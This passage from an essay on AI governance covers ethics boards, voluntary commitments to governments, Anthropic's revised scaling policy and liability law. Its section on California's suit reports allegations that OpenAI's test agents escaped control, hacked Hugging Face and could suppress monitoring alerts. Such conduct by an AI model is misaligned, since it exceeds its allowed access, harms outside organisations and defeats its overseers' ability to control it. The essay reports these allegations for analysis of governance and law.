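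Neither Friedman's old board nor the new council appears to have had a say in Edmonton. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the city's police commission reviewed the plan and raised no objection. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police did not have her office's approval, and the police replied that they had to send her an assessment but did not need her permission. The commission's chair expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

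If the board's account is right, it delayed facial recognition by about six years. But Motorola, Axon's closest competitor, also chose not to use the technology to identify people through police cameras, citing its own ethical principles. Public anger about surveillance and racial injustice was pushing several large technology companies in the same direction at the time, so Axon might have held off for some of those years without a board. The case for the board's influence is stronger for 2019, when the board objected before the company decided, than for later years.

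Schuett and colleagues compare how these boards and some others work, and few of them had any power to decide:

| Board | Members | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | 8 | Nothing; it was to advise on hard cases |
| Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | 12 | Nothing; Axon rejected its advice several times |
| Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee | 20 | Nothing on its own; it advises the company's leaders |
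| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram |

Schuett and colleagues knew of only one board whose decisions bound the company, Meta's Oversight Board. It is a separate legal body, which Meta funds through a trust, and a contract obliges Meta to follow its rulings. If Meta ignored them, the worst legal consequence would be a claim for breach of contract. The board's power covers the moderation of posts and does not extend to vetoing the release of an AI model. Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to resist giving a board that much power over AI, because it would limit their own.

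Members of internal committees know the company and can get information easily. DeepMind's committee played an important part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But managers can disband an internal committee whenever they like, and its members risk their careers if they oppose a product. Members of an advisory board with no veto can still publish their objections, or they can resign, as members of Axon's board did. But they can resign only once, and the company then has fewer critics to consult.

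### Review

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics both began asking authors to include a statement on the ethical or social impact of their research. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) summarises several studies of how researchers responded. Researchers often skipped a required statement or wrote very little, treating it as a formality. Those who wrote more tended to emphasise the benefits and avoid discussing possible harms.

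Smith-Doerr and Vardi saw chemists treat compulsory ethics training in much the same way, but the AI researchers had some better reasons for doing so. Authors may have been reluctant to be candid because the reviewers deciding whether to accept their paper would read the statement. Theorists often found it hard to foresee any consequences of their work. Many computer scientists also said they had little training in ethics and little guidance suited to their field.

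The studies measured what researchers wrote about impact, not whether writing about it led anyone to change or abandon a project. Markus and colleagues' own analysis of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 gives a rough idea of the wider effect. About 12 per cent had a main research question about society, and the amount of such content rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend. The analysis covered abstracts, introductions and conclusions, where one would expect a change if impact statements had made researchers think differently about their projects. It's a crude test, because it counted both medical applications and warnings about misuse as social content, and didn't separate papers written for conferences that required statements from the others.

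Teams made up entirely of computer scientists wrote 49 per cent of all the sentences about social matters in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024. The new rules might have contributed to this rise. Markus and colleagues suggest that attitudes in computer science may be shifting, and impact statements could have helped with that. But they also suggest that the field may be moving from basic to applied research, which would raise the share too.

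Conferences evidently weren't enforcing the required statement strictly if authors could leave it out. A newer scheme, the Ethics and Society Review, tries to make a project's funding depend on whether the researchers have engaged with its ethical and social consequences. Like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, it relies on control of grants, and it reaches researchers before they start work.

### Pledges to governments

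In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

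Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76 per cent of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Nvidia got 50, Palantir and four others got 37 each, and Apple got 13.

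A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might also have a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to protect those weights, but some of them, such as Scale AI, mostly don't build models.

But the method was also generous in places. Four of the 30 points were for marking AI-made sound and images, and companies that make no such models could get all four automatically. Those four points are 13 per cent of the total, the same as Apple's entire score. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its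 platforms prevents it from detecting abuse.

The 16 companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection had documents showing that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. None of the companies met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

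The scores don't show how much the pledge changed, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the signing and no comparison with companies that didn't sign. There are some signs that the companies already differed before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the companies had promised. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the rest. The forum publishes guidance to help companies follow such commitments, but companies that join a safety association were probably more willing to follow them to begin with.

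The White House created no system for monitoring the companies and set no penalties for breaking their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they have done to meet it and what they would have done anyway. Claims about what they would have done anyway would be hard to verify, but even a reporting date would have given outsiders something to check.

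The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised something easier to verify, a published safety framework by February 2025. In early 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least four of the 16 signatories had none that the two considered similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic had its framework before Seoul, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too, so the Seoul promise could account for at most the other nine. That would still be a better result than one could confidently attribute to the White House commitments, perhaps because the Seoul commitments specified a document and a deadline.

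### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model's abilities passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

There is reasonable evidence that this changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) reports that, to meet its own rules, it developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and switched on the full set of stricter safeguards in May 2025. When tests couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the company applied the safeguards anyway. Without the rule, it might have treated that uncertainty as a reason to release the model and wait for better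 evidence. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company worried about a scandal might have built the filters without a policy. Still, a promise could plausibly affect decisions by settling in advance what to do in doubtful cases.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer includes the commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. For example,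 the research organisation RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons came from a worry about competition, which many signatories of the July letter would later express too. Anthropic added that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

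The old promise had been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had used the clause, it would have had to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. But it had let people believe the promise was binding, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

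Williams and Freund, who work at a research centre on AI governance, were dismayed at first but came to approve cautiously. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could have paused when the promise required it and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk a new model added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which it did. They prefer honesty to a promise nobody would keep, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

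Even on that view, the company gave up a way to show governments that the danger was serious. An actual pause would have been a credible sign because it would have been expensive. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company goes ahead would have much less effect. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had. Amodei's November 2026 proposals for legislation partly answered this criticism.

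These events fit the prediction that people mostly make the sacrifices that are easy for them. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place, and by its own account those had come at a reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise about future safeguards, which might have been ruinous, before it had to choose between keeping the promise and continuing. It is therefore impossible to know whether the promise would ever have stopped the company.

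Anthropic also changed its rules on AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a single, higher threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company must pursue the goals in its own published plan. Five months later, hundreds of Anthropic's employees signed the letter warning about this kind of automation.

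In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on what competitors are doing, the board of directors and a separate trust must approve the report. This gives outsiders more information than the old policy did, but most of it comes from the company.

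Anthropic can also still rewrite the policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the February revision. Revision can improve a policy when the technology changes so quickly, and Williams and Freund welcome it. They worry more that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken their promises without offering any new reports in return.

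Anthropic must have an independent reviewer examine its risk reports only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant part of the text from the public version. Anthropic said it did not go further because no well-established organisations existed to do the work. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help to create such organisations by promising to use them.

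## Laws and lawsuits on whether promises create liability

The companies that broke such promises risked little beyond their reputations. Courts can make breaking a promise more expensive, because lawyers may use the promise as evidence of what a careful company would have done, or challenge it as misleading the public. Some new laws also require companies to follow the safety policies they publish. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over its assurances about safety, but the case has barely begun.

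### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Suppose a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence case, the family has to show that the company owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused the death, and that the death is a harm the law compensates. The company can't dispute the harm, but it will contest the rest. It can argue that it had no duty to a stranger, that the criminal caused the death, and that he could have found the same help elsewhere. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise the claims.

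Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, and without it there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage. If the safeguard removes the whole risk, it prevents an expected loss of $50 million, five times its cost, so a company that goes without it is negligent. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and the company could reasonably do without it.

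Hand's formula, unlike minimax regret, includes a point at which a company has done enough. Suppose each additional $10 million safeguard halves the remaining risk. The first saves $25 million on average, the second $12.5 million and the third $6.25 million, so a reasonable company buys only the first two. A frightened researcher there might still feel she should demand a third and a fourth.

The probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate. If it were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $500,000 and the company wouldn't need the safeguard. Surveys of researchers can't settle the probability, because the answers change so much with the wording of the question. In any case, judges seldom ask juries to do this arithmetic. They usually ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and juries can consider what the rest of the industry does.

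Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1928 two tugs, one of them named the T.J. Hooper, lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners responsible because receivers were cheap and available, and an industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

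The T.J. Hooper case matters for AI because the industry is small and its companies copy one another. Now that about a dozen of them have published safety frameworks, a company without a framework will find it hard to argue that a reasonable developer doesn't need one. But a company that does everything its rivals do could still lose. The tug owners lost because they could have bought radios, so an AI company would have a better defence if nobody yet knew how to build the missing safeguard.

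A company's own policy can count against it in the same way. Courts often let a jury hear that a defendant broke its internal rules, but they don't treat this as proof of negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. A promise can also help create the duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly may be liable if this increases the danger or if people relied on the protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, along with defective design and failure to warn. The doctrine would be harder to apply to a catastrophe, since most victims would never have heard of the company's safety framework, let alone relied on it.

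### Misleading statements

Consumer protection law has an advantage over negligence law for anyone worried about catastrophe because it lets a state sue before the disaster happens. The state has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for presenting ChatGPT as safe for children, and the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon led to the suit. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion in damages.

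Privacy policies are the most encouraging precedent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, began treating broken privacy promises as deception in the late 1990s. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement over its privacy promises.

Courts have also considered promises about ethics. In the 1990s, Nike publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, saying that the statements were false. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI. Nike argued that its statements were part of a political debate, but in 2002 California's highest court let the suit continue because Nike had been telling potential customers about its own business. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether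 its statements were true.

Vague promises are much safer for a company than specific factual claims. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's code of conduct, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the suit. It reasoned that a code of ethics states aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will live up to them. The case concerned misleading investors, but a court might well take the same view of a promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A claim such as "We monitor every test around the clock" is riskier because a court can find out whether it is true.

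Many of the consumer cases against OpenAI concern chatbots and children. At least eight states had sued before California did, and Alabama had ordered the company to hand over records for a deceptive-practices investigation (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Consumer protection law also covers statements about far larger dangers. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

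Anthropic also faced legal risk over its disclosures when it sold shares to the public in November, because US securities law lets buyers sue over a false statement or important omission in the sale documents. In an amended filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The policy was voluntary, but keeping quiet would have been risky because investors might care whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Such disclosures also protect the company, because it is harder for investors to complain about a danger that it warned them of.

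### California's suit against OpenAI

The state's case starts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out or removed protections when it trained and experimented with its models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

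Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety and letting agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state must weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. This resembles Hand's comparison of a precaution with the loss it prevents.

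OpenAI's promises matter mainly to the first claim. The state says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court papers, reports that one of these policies was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring. If the summary is right, prosecutors are using this voluntary safety framework to show what the company led people to expect.

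Bonta also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings could matter a good deal to the nuisance claim, since they would make it hard for the company to deny knowing about the hazard. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was hazardous. But judges disagree about how far nuisance law should reach, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to treat the marketing of opioid painkillers as a public nuisance.

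In the complaint, Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI staff on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Worried researchers wrote the warning to influence governments and their own managers, and a state government is now using it as evidence against the company. This is a clearer legal effect than most ethics initiatives have had, though the court may give the warning little weight.

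Some of the most damaging material comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

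The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits it made through them, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counted | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the agents took against Hugging Face | about 17,600 | $88 million |
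| Each customer who saw a misleading statement | 1 million, for illustration | $5 billion |

The smallest of these penalties would be trivial for OpenAI. An order to test its models differently could affect the company far more than the penalties, because it would apply to every later model.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He also described the company's efforts since July as extensive and transparent, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places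 they shouldn't have. But the tug owners could likewise have said that other tugs lacked radios. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

A newer California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), makes safety frameworks binding. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state and may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage the risk.

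The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below mass death. The Act covers only certain kinds of incident, including help with biological weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

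A company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Legislators reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to another analysis by the Legislature's staff. They also exempted statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and they let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so victims can't use it to claim compensation. A company that could save $10 million by ignoring its framework might find a single $1 million fine worth paying. However, a court could count several violations, and the bad publicity might do more damage than the fine.

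SB 53 specifies what a framework must cover but lets the company decide how strict to make it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Under the version she agreed with legislators, large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The agreement set a start date of 1 January 2027.

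The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that it complies. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

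Signing the European code can also reduce a fine, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting the amount. A separate EU directive on product liability applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless.

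### Promises as a defence

A company that has followed its published framework will cite that as evidence of reasonable care, and several proposals would give such evidence much greater weight. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI and signed the July letter, proposed in 2025 that government-supervised private bodies certify frontier developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have made certification a defence against claims for injury and property damage. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with AI, if the developers publish certain documents about their models.

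The case for such a trade is that juries know little about AI and lawsuits take years, while a specialist body could revise its standards every few months. The trade would also give companies a reason to submit to inspection voluntarily. But certifiers that depend on developers' fees might compete to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Full immunity would also weaken the reason to do more than the certificate requires. In the earlier example, if a certifier required only the first $10 million safeguard, an immune company would have no legal reason to buy the second, even though that safeguard would save $12.5 million on average.

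A weaker version would have courts presume that a certified company took reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. That would preserve some of the incentive, but companies would be less sure they were safe from lawsuits, so fewer might volunteer.

Liability can also encourage companies to promise less. If monitoring failed for a week at two companies, one that had promised continuous monitoring and one that had promised monitoring "as appropriate", only the first would plainly have broken its promise, and only the first would be in obvious danger of a fine under SB 53. A lawyer who read both frameworks would advise the first company to copy the second. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that fear of liability was the cause, but the looser goals that replaced the commitment would be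 harder to enforce.

Warnings carry the same risk. If a company's statements about danger help to prove that it foresaw an accident, its lawyers may want researchers to write fewer of them. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The law already addresses a similar problem with repairs. In California and federal courts, a plaintiff can't use repairs that a company makes after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because otherwise companies would be reluctant to make them. Promises and warnings from before an accident get no such protection. SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements helps a little, but lawyers can still quote a sincere warning in a negligence case.

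### Losses too large to pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the Hand example, the safeguard costs $10 million and the expected loss is $50 million. But a company worth only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 billion × 1/1,000, or $5 million. It saves money by leaving out the safeguard, even if it is certain to lose every lawsuit. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, its expected loss would fall to $2.5 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

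The largest AI companies are worth far more than $5 billion, and some could pay for a $50 billion disaster. None could pay for a pandemic that killed five million people, which would come to $50 trillion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use. Lawsuits also couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that companies should pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a near miss has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and a catastrophe that would do $50 billion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding $500 million to the damages for every near miss would cost the company $50 million on average, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe. Courts would probably resist awards of that size. The US Supreme Court said in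 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, a $500 million award would be fifty times the harm.

For the worst outcomes, rules and court orders that apply beforehand are more useful than compensation afterwards. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order like that could prevent a catastrophe too large for damages to cover. But a judge would have to decide which guardrails are good enough, with much the same uncertainty about probabilities that makes Hand's formula difficult to apply.

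### Whether researchers are liable themselves

An individual researcher is very unlikely to pay damages for an AI catastrophe. Employees can be personally liable for harm they cause through carelessness at work, but injured people usually sue the employer, which is legally responsible for its employees' conduct and has more money. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, unless the employees were following orders they believed to be unlawful.

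Failing to act is even less likely to lead to liability, because American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. If a researcher suspects that another company's model is dangerous and tells nobody, the victims could not sue her for her silence. Liability is less clear for someone who ignores an alarm when her job is to watch for escaping agents, because she has taken on the task of protecting others. Engineers face much greater legal risk when they act. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop the software that cheated emissions tests, received a 40-month prison sentence in 2017.

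Some recent suits name individuals, mostly OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold him personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued him and the company. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also lists ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors as defendants, and California's suit allows for 100 unidentified defendants. Lawyers include such placeholders so that they can add people later, and their inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has accused a particular researcher.

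SB 53 places its duties on companies and protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among the law's main provisions. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, and it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. The employees who signed the June 2024 letter complained that whistleblower laws didn't cover dangers nobody had yet regulated. But an older California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of a statute, and ignoring a published framework now violates SB 53. A researcher at a large developer in California who reports that her employer has ignored its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law.
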